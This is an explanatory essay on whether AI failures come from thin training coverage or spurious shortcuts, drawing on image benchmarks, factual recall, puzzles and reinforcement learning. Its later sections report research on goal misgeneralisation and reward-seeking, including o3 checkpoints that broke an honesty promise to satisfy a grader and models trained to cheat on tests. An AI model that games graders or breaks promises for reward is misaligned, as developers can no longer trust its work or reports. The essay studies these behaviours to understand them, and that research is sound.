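Large models learn from billions of web pages and captioned pictures, so few test questions are entirely unlike anything in their training data. There are two views of what causes the remaining failures. One is that web-scale data now cover most tests that were meant to be unfamiliar, as CLIP's training data cover drawings, and models fail mainly on objects, facts and combinations that are rare in the data. The other is that a larger sample of the web contains the same correlations as a smaller one, so models keep learning shortcuts no matter how much data developers add.

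Adding more data of the same kind should help more with a coverage gap than with a shortcut. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 captioned pictures of polar bears, 9,800 on snow and 200 on grass. A collection five times as large, gathered in the same way, would have about 1,000 bears on grass. If a model failed on such pictures because it had seen too few of them, the extra 800 should help a lot. If it failed because it relied on snow to recognize polar bears, they should help less, because 98% of the bears would still be on snow. The contrast isn't perfectly sharp, since more counterexamples can also weaken a shortcut.

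The pattern of a model's errors also helps identify the mechanism. As with smaller classifiers, wrong answers that follow a cue suggest a shortcut, while errors that are concentrated on rare material, or that disappear once the user supplies a missing fact, suggest a coverage gap.

### Spurious cues in questions about pictures

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* starts from a model's errors instead of from suspected cues. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks wrong. GPT-4o itself then flagged 1,717 of these errors as ones that a spurious cue might explain, and human reviewers agreed on 194. A typical cue is an umbrella, which may lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy when the sun is visibly shining.

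The team then generated ten pictures with each cue and ten without it, all with the same question and correct answer. They kept a cue if at least one of three models scored 30 or more percentage points lower on the pictures that contained it. The resulting test, SpuriVerse, has 124 cues.

The 194 confirmed cases are 1.7% of GPT-4o's errors, but the share caused by spurious cues could be higher or lower. Nobody reviewed the 9,508 errors that GPT-4o had screened out, and if spurious cues caused only 5% of those, the total share would be 6%. Reviewers would also miss cues that people can't recognise, such as the difference between colour channels that Nagarajan and colleagues found. The share could be lower because 70 of the 194 cases failed the test with generated pictures, and some of the 124 that passed may have done so by luck. A model that was right half the time with or without the cue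 would show a 30-point drop by chance about 13% of the time, and at least one of three such models would do so about a third of the time. The errors are also not a random sample of GPT-4o's mistakes in ordinary use, since one of the four benchmarks consists of questions chosen because models find them hard.

The team tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows six of them:

| Model | Original pictures with a misleading cue | Generated pictures with the cue | Random questions from the same benchmarks |
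|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Across all 15 models, accuracy was 35 to 67 points lower on the original pictures than on random questions, and 30 to 50 points lower on the generated pictures. These gaps probably overstate the effect of the cues, because GPT-4o had already failed all the original questions, so they were likely to be hard for other models too. Comparing the generated pictures with and without the cue would be fairer, but the team used that comparison to select the cues.

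A coverage gap could explain some of these errors, because umbrellas are also photographed less often in sunshine than in rain. Other errors could simply be poor recognition rather than reliance on a spurious cue, since one category covers objects that look alike, such as a mannequin and a person. But warning GPT-4o in the prompt about possible spurious features raised its accuracy on the original pictures from 16% to 42%, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by only two points. The warning gave the model no new information about the pictures, so it must already have had what it needed to answer correctly for some of them.

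Fine-tuning points the same way. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model, on some of the cues and tested it on about 25 others:

| Fine-tuning data | Original pictures with unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original pictures with other cues | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with other cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
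| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

If the errors came from missing knowledge about umbrellas or ski poles, training on other objects should not have fixed so many of them. The control with ordinary questions also rules out a general benefit from practice. But the model may only have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which would itself be a shortcut and would explain the 14-point loss on ordinary questions.

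### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Older robustness tests may reveal little about CLIP's shortcuts, because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, therefore built a test around CLIP's errors. They collected photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations, and labelled the background of each. They kept only the animals for which one CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between the best and worst backgrounds. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

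The finished test, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 "easy" and 5,926 "hard" photographs of 45 kinds of animal. Wang and colleagues used the model in the first row of the table to select the photographs, so its drop in accuracy is probably inflated. The last column divides the error rate on hard photographs by the error rate on easy ones.

| CLIP model | Training pictures | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Ratio of error rates |
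|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, carefully filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

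Five times as much data from the same source reduced the drop in accuracy by less than two points, which supports the view that scale preserves correlations. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better-filtered data help. Both reduce the drop in points, but the ratio of error rates barely changes, so these models may make fewer errors of every kind without relying any less on the background.

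Wang and colleagues also found that the background affected CLIP more than it affected ImageNet classifiers. This is only weak evidence that CLIP is more prone to shortcuts, because they had chosen photographs that were hard for a CLIP model.

Two later studies question whether the background causes most of the drop. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) grouped similar patches of each picture, blocked CLIP's access to one group at a time, and measured how much this weakened the match between the picture and CLIP's answer. They counted an error as background-driven if the most influential patches lay outside the animal. Their CLIP model got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. Such errors therefore occurred on 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, which explains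 about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. In most of the errors, CLIP confused animals that look alike.

This method probably misses part of the background's influence. Suppose CLIP labels a polar bear on grass "brown bear". The most influential patches would lie on the bear, so the error would not count as background-driven, even if snow behind the same bear would have changed the label to "polar bear".

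Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, removed the background instead. They cut out each animal, placed it on plain grey and enlarged it to fill the frame. The gap between easy and hard photographs fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The remaining gap suggests that the animals in the hard photographs are themselves harder to recognise, perhaps because of their pose or because they are partly hidden. The 6.5-point reduction is probably an upper estimate of the background's effect, because enlarging the animals also removed differences in size. Together, the two studies suggest that the background explains between a tenth and two fifths of the drop, although they used different CLIP models.

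Agarwal and colleagues still found that CLIP relies on backgrounds. They used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens, and accuracy fell by an average of 24 points. Damage to the objects is unlikely to explain the drop, since people in their study rated how well the edits preserved the objects at 4.86 out of 5. But many of the edited pictures show combinations of object and setting that were rare or absent in CLIP's training data, so a coverage gap could account for much of the drop. The background caused 15.6% of the errors on these pictures, more than twice its share on CounterAnimal.

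Some of CLIP's failures fit neither mechanism well. *From What to How* (2025) identified more than 220 cases in which parts of the model responded to the wrong thing. Spurious visual cues affected CLIP less than they affected simple linear classifiers, but CLIP was much weaker when a label had two meanings, such as "crane", or when a picture contained writing. Both meanings are common on the web, and the label alone doesn't indicate which the user wants.

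### Rare facts and unlikely answers

The clearest evidence that thin coverage limits language models comes from factual questions. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when more such documents existed, much as CLIP does better on concepts with more training images. This relationship held for several sets of questions and for models with up to 176 billion parameters, and the study found evidence that it is causal.

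A shortcut explains this result much less well. A question about an obscure person's date of birth does not contain enough information to work out the date, so a model that has not learned it can only guess. A spurious cue may influence the guess, but it is not why the model does not know the date. Supplying relevant documents with the question also made accuracy depend less on how often the fact appeared in training, as expected if the problem was missing information.

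The models in that study are now four years old. Larger models already retained more rare facts, but the study estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on the rarest facts through training alone.

Frequency can also affect accuracy when the model isn't missing a fact. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that this would make them sensitive to the probability of the answer, and less so to the probability of the input, even in tasks with a single right answer. In one test, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 correctly decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

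Bayes' theorem shows how this can happen:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer}).$$

Suppose a model's decoding is slightly uncertain, so that the coded message favors the right answer over a wrong one by 9 to 1. If the wrong answer is 100 times as common in ordinary text, the odds for the right answer become 9 to 100, and the model gives it a probability of about 8%.

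Here a coverage gap and a shortcut are hard to tell apart. Unlikely sequences are rare in the training text by definition, but the model may also be using the likelihood of a sentence as a cue to the answer. The two accuracy figures fit both explanations. The wrong answers would better distinguish them, because a model that relies on this cue should tend to replace unlikely words with more likely ones.

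### Sentence patterns and subject areas

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) examined whether models use grammar as a shortcut. If geography questions often follow one part-of-speech pattern, a model might learn to recognise the subject by that pattern and rely too little on the words. In their example, a model that correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning.

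To test this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open family of language models, on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on the original sentences, rewordings that changed the pattern, and sentences that belonged to another kind of fact.

| Model | Original sentence | Reworded sentence | Sentence from another kind of fact |
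|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 93% | 53% | 42% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 92% | 75% | 51% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 94% | 84% | 40% |

Pattern and kind of fact were perfectly correlated in the fine-tuning data, so the last column also tests combinations missing from that data. The rewordings help to separate the two explanations because they are unfamiliar too. The largest model lost 10 points on unfamiliar wording and 54 on familiar wording from the wrong kind of fact. Reliance on the pattern explains this difference better than unfamiliarity does. The smallest model lost 40 and 51 points, so unfamiliarity could explain most of both losses.

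The pattern was less clearly a spurious cue. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the sentences neutral, so each one stated only that two things were related. A person has both a birthplace and an occupation, and a model could use only the sentence pattern to tell which of them was the correct answer in the training data.

Results for models without this fine-tuning were mixed. OLMo 2 7B's accuracy at judging whether a tweet was positive or negative fell from 85% to 48% when the instruction followed a pattern from another task. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence implies another fell from 61% to 46%, while the larger Llama 4 Maverick's fell only from 84% to 81%. In *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the format and irrelevant details of questions and also concluded that language models rely heavily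 on superficial cues.

### A family puzzle with different numbers

A more natural test changes only details that should not matter. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used a short puzzle in which Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is also his sister.

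Most of the results for older models come from the first version of the study, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024). GPT-4o was right in 65% of trials, Claude 3 Opus in 43%, and most other models in less than 20%. These figures are averages, and accuracy varied widely between versions of the puzzle. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had one brother and four sisters.

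When models failed, their most common wrong answer was the number of sisters stated in the puzzle. A shortcut would produce this error, since copying the number next to the word "sisters" answers many simple questions correctly. Nezhurina and colleagues also gave the models easier questions about the same family, and most models got nearly all of them right. Their success on one of these, how many brothers Alice's sister has, is weak evidence because copying a number gives the right answer. Another question asked how many girls there were in total. The answer is again the number of sisters plus one, which copying can't produce, so the models were able to count Alice among the girls.

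Copying does not explain why the numbers in the puzzle matter, because a model can copy a four as easily as a one. Perhaps puzzles with small families are more common in training text, which would make the model more likely to use the right method on them. Nobody has counted these puzzles, so this is a guess.

Adding the missing examples helped only narrowly. Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on versions of the puzzle, which raised its accuracy from near zero to near 100% on most of them. The model still did poorly on a closely related puzzle about a brother and a sister. The training had filled a gap in coverage, but the model may have learned only to add one to the number of sisters, which would be a new shortcut. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did well on the original puzzle and poorly on the related one. It was released a month after the original puzzle became public, so its training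 data may have included similar examples.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview was right almost every time on the original puzzle and on a harder one about cousins, where GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored below 20%. On a puzzle about overlapping circles of colleagues, its accuracy still ranged from under 60% to over 80% depending on a single number in the puzzle. The 2026 version of the study also reports large swings in accuracy for DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but any model can still be tested by varying irrelevant details.

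### Unstated requirements

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this question to study how models weigh an obvious cue, the short distance, against an unstated requirement.

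They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking:

$$s(d) = \ln p(\text{walk}) - \ln p(\text{drive}).$$

A positive score means the model prefers to walk. As a comparison, they asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense at short distances. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its score for the car wash would stay negative at every distance. If the requirement were just one more piece of evidence, the car-wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but lie lower:

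$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta.$$

All seven models fit the second formula. The two curves correlated at 0.80 to 0.97, and the requirement lowered the score by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. Six models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer because its scores favoured walking only slightly to begin with. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was 0.9, so a shift of about −2.5 was enough to make it recommend driving.

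The wrong answers follow the cue so closely that they are strong evidence of a shortcut. A coverage gap may still explain why the shift was too small, though Li and colleagues did not test this. People seldom write that a car must be present for someone to wash it, so models may have few examples that show how much this requirement matters.

Fourteen models also answered 500 questions written with other cues and requirements. As the same cue became weaker, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% and then to 84%. The models did worst on requirements like the one at the car wash, where some object has to be at the destination. They met these 62% of the time, compared with 82–93% for the other kinds.

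#### When the requirement does not apply

A model that always recommends driving would get the car-wash question right without considering the requirement. Li and colleagues therefore built 100 pairs of questions that differ by a few words. The requirement applies in one version but not in the other, for example because the user is only going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The table shows how often models chose the action that meets the requirement in each version. The difference between the two columns is 0 for a model that ignores the requirement and 1 for one that always responds to it correctly.

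| Model | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The tests used the versions available in July 2026. The figure for people is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which most raters had agreed.

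The strongest models now rarely miss a requirement, but they often assume one that doesn't exist. In those cases, the words "car wash" may have become a cue for driving. A coverage gap could explain this about equally well, since people rarely write about visiting a car wash without a car. Models also still miss real requirements in some cases. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

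Asking four of the models to think step by step changed the difference between the columns by less than 0.02. Only one of twelve planned combinations of prompt and model gave a reliable improvement, of 0.04. Automatic grading can introduce the same error. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes when it graded the answers without a note describing the requirement, but with the note it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in cases where the requirement did not apply.

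### Why nobody has measured each mechanism's share

On this evidence, the dominant mechanism depends on the task. Thin coverage better explains failures to recall a rare fact, because a model can't get the fact by reading the question more carefully. Shortcuts better explain failures in which a model follows a conspicuous cue even though it can answer a closely related question, or the same question after a warning. Examples include the Alice puzzle, the car-wash question and many of the pictures in SpuriVerse.

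None of these studies shows which kind of failure is more common, because each selected one kind to study. SpuriVerse contains errors that people had attributed to a cue, CounterAnimal contains the backgrounds on which a CLIP model did worst, and the study of rare facts covered only facts. Differences between their error rates would reflect how researchers chose the questions more than how the models behave.

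A proper estimate of each mechanism's share of failures would start with a random sample from ordinary use. For each failure, researchers would edit the suspected cue and count similar examples in the training data. Some failures would be affected by the edit and also have few similar training examples, so the two shares could add up to more than 100%. Counting requires the training data, which the developers of the most capable models do not publish. For now, outside researchers could attempt this only on open models, which may fail for different reasons.

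## Spurious cues and task coverage in reinforcement learning

Most models in the earlier experiments learned from examples that came with the right answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called an agent makes attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use RL after pretraining, often with an automatic grader. The grader might run the model's code against tests and give a reward if the code passes.

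In reinforcement learning, a spurious cue is anything that accompanies reward in training but may not do so later, such as a place on the screen or an intermediate step. Coverage depends both on the tasks that developers set and on the solutions the agent happens to try, because an agent generates much of its own training data.

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program can generate an unlimited number of levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, reports that agents trained on enough levels learn to play almost perfectly on all of them.

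The coin is always at the end of the level, no matter how many levels the program generates. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The number of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.1% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

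The agent's behaviour fit both "run to the right" and "run to the wall", since the coin sat next to a wall in training. To test which rule it had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far, so it had learned to go right. The critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different spurious cue from the same levels. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference.

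The agent might have learned to seek the coin instead, since both rules earned the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever rule is easier, much as simplicity bias leads classifiers to use simple features. In a maze game, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it relied more on colour than shape.

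A spurious cue can also be a useful step toward the reward. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

### How much variety removed the cue

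Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with randomly placed coins in some levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the agents' tendency to run past the coin, and a higher share reduced it further. This effect from so few counterexamples is surprising, because about 5% of the training pictures in Waterbirds contradict the background cue, yet ordinary training often leaves classifiers dependent on it. The difference may arise because a coin looks much the same in every level and is easier to recognise than a bird.

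Placing coins at random breaks the link between the coin and the end of the level, but it also exposes the agent to coins in new places, so this experiment can't separate the two effects. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) comes closer. During training, coins could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. The agent then coped with coins throughout the level, although it had never trained with one in the other 80%. The missing positions did little harm once the end of the level no longer predicted the reward exactly.

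A small amount of variety in training isn't always enough to stop an agent from relying on a spurious cue. When the goal in a maze was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the goal at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. If the goal is never far from the corner, going to the corner first loses little reward, which may explain why the agent continued to rely on location.

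### Competent and incompetent failures

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent earns little reward in a new setting because it competently pursues the wrong goal. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. This resembles the difference between a shortcut and a coverage gap. An agent that runs past the coin is following a cue, while an agent that gets stuck in an unfamiliar part of a level may never have learned what to do there.

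To make the contrast exact, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. One is that the agent is heading for some goal, and the other is that it follows a fixed rule with no goal. The agent's behaviour is goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau),$$

where each side is the probability of the path under one explanation, averaged over many possible goals or rules.

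They tested this definition on a small grid. One program went to the place where the goal had been in training, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another program had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed, and the method gave it a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger environments.

Goal misgeneralisation also requires broad coverage. An agent trained on only a few levels tends to memorise sequences of moves, which fail at once in a new level. The agent that could run competently past the coin needed training on many varied levels.

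### The grader as a cue

When a grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, a model that follows the developers' intentions behaves the same as one that follows the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) refers to the tendency to follow the grader as reward-seeking, and measures it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its information about the grader changes.

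The team made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In the first copy's set, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. In the second copy's set, these preferences were reversed. If the first copy used double quotation marks more often than the second, the model was following the grader more than the users. The team taught the preferences through training because a model might treat preferences stated in a prompt as false or as part of a test.

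The documents describe two conflicting authorities because an earlier design with only one failed. In that design, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after training on documents in which EU law required it. In its written reasoning, the model assumed that the leadership would want to comply with the law.

Let $a$ be the share of answers in a given style when the grader prefers that style and the other authority prefers the alternative, and let $b$ be the share when the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in log-odds,

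$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

A positive value means that the model follows the grader more than the other authority. To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right authority for each version.

The main experiment used checkpoints, or saved versions, from one capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more, though the strength of the trend varied. Results for comparisons between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little, so later checkpoints were not just more responsive to invented documents in general.

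Another test gave the model a coding task that it could complete only by breaking its earlier promise to be honest. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards completing the task and a leadership that prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers completing the task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 trials per condition, and the gap calculated with the formula above.

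| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it was trained on any documents. The documents therefore didn't cause its dishonesty, but they did make it honest when the grader rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general.

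These results come from a single training run, and the effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL. The effect may depend on the amount or kind of RL. Højmark and colleagues also found that training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

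#### Why more tasks may not remove this cue

Developers can move a coin away from the end of a level, but they can't separate reward from the grader, because the grader assigns the reward. Following the grader earns as much reward as following the developers' intentions on tasks where the grader is right, and more on tasks where it is wrong. Adding new tasks therefore never gives the intended strategy an advantage unless the grader improves too.

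Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. The training instructions permit or request the behaviour that the grader mistakenly rewards, so following the grader no longer conflicts with the instructions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that this can make well-aligned motivations almost as successful in training as reward-seeking. It also says that reward-seeking or similar motivations are far from certain to arise. Højmark and colleagues note that the technique can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new settings.

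### Why variety may favour a general strategy

Running to the right earns reward only in games like CoinRun, whereas working out what the grader checks can earn reward in programming, mathematics and many other tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

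A related account uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution. In the simplest case, training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward $r$. If $z$ is 1 for attempts that show a trait and 0 for the rest, the share with the trait changes by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, z)}{\bar{r}},$$

where the bars denote averages. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 40% of the others. The average reward is 0.44 and the covariance is 0.032, so the share rises by about 7 points, to 27%. The equation contains only the covariance, so a trait can spread because it accompanies success, even if it does not cause it. This is how a spurious cue spreads in RL.

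Variety matters because it determines how much practice each strategy gets. Suppose developers can afford $T$ attempts, divided equally among $N$ environments, and a fraction $c$ of what a model learns about a strategy in one environment carries over to each of the others. In any one environment, the strategy then benefits from the equivalent of

$$\frac{T}{N}\left[1 + c\,(N-1)\right]$$

attempts. With 10,000 attempts in a single environment, a local trick and a general strategy both get 10,000. With 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100, while a strategy with $c = 0.5$ gets 5,050. The added variety has made the local cue harder to learn and given the general strategy a large relative advantage.

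*Physics of RL*, a blog post, presents an earlier toy model of the same idea. According to the post, the argument requires that reasoning about reward helps a model succeed or improve quickly, on average, and carries over between environments at least as well as local skills do. In simulations with these assumptions, reward-seeking became more likely as environments became more varied. But the toy model treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that improving at a task without reasoning about reward does not improve attempts that use such reasoning. The post calls some of these assumptions unrealistic.

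There is some evidence for the first condition. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward in training. But variety should also favour any other skill that carries over. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gave the example of arithmetic, which is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The argument therefore implies that variety favours general strategies, only some of which are harmful. Avoiding the obvious answer, which a vision-language model may have learned to do from fine-tuning on varied SpuriVerse cues, would be another general strategy.

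#### What experiments have tested

Researchers have tested the accounting behind these theories more directly than the prediction about variety. Apollo Research verified its decomposition on several RL pipelines. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the Price equation while training a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The traits were patterns in the model's internal activity, which the researchers identified with a sparse autoencoder. They kept each answer's trait score fixed during training, so the average score could change only if some answers became more or less common.

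The equation accurately described how the traits changed. A trait's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, but the size and course of the change varied between traits. The main comparison includes only three traits, and all the training problems were of one kind.

Testing the prediction about variety requires separate training runs with the same amount of compute but different numbers of environments. The o3 results don't make this comparison because they follow one run over time. Reward-seeking grew with more training, but that could happen with or without varied tasks. *Physics of RL* proposes starting with small experiments that train models on different subsets of environments and measure how much each strategy carries over.

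### Solutions the model rarely tries

RL can reinforce a solution only if the model produces it at least occasionally. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all earn the same reward, so the reward does not indicate which to make more likely. This is also a coverage problem, but in the model's answers rather than its inputs.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure it with what they call the coverage profile. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a reference source, such as a good solver, gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, and let $\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)$ be the pretrained model's probability for the same answer. The profile is

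$$\operatorname{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat{\pi}) = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

where the problems come from the task and the answers from the reference source. It is the share of reference answers that the model gives at most $1/N$ as often as the source does. Despite the name, a lower value means better coverage.

Suppose a solver always gives the one correct answer to each of 100 problems. A model gives that answer with a probability of 1 in 50 for 90 of the problems and 1 in a million for the other 10. The ratio of the solver's probability to the model's is therefore 50 for the first group and a million for the second. Only the second group's ratio exceeds 100, so the coverage profile at $N = 100$ is 0.10. If the model makes 100 attempts at each problem, it has an 87% chance of finding the answer to a problem in the first group and a 0.01% chance for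 one in the second.

Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, which samples $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. For RL methods that update the model, such as GRPO, which compares the rewards of several attempts at the same problem, they say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary". It is therefore plausible but unproven that RL can only amplify solutions that already have enough probability under the pretrained model.

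Cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining progress, can be a poor guide to this kind of coverage. It averages over all answers, while the coverage profile counts the answers that the model gives far too little probability. In one experiment on graph problems, a closely related average improved throughout training, while the coverage profile sometimes got worse.

A model can have good coverage of inputs but poor coverage of answers. It may have trained on thousands of similar problems and still almost never produce the right solution. Conversely, it may solve an unfamiliar problem in one attempt out of ten, which gives RL plenty to reinforce. The two kinds of coverage are connected through pretraining, however. Chen and colleagues consider good coverage for a task unlikely unless the pretraining data include good answers to it reasonably often.

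Poor coverage of answers can also produce a shortcut. Suppose that in 5% of its attempts, a model tries a trick that fools the grader half the time. The intended solution always earns the reward, but the model tries it only once in 100,000 attempts. In 1,000 attempts, the trick earns about 25 rewards and the intended solution almost certainly earns none, so training reinforces the trick. Training on more problems of the same kind wouldn't change this, but first fine-tuning the model on some worked solutions might.
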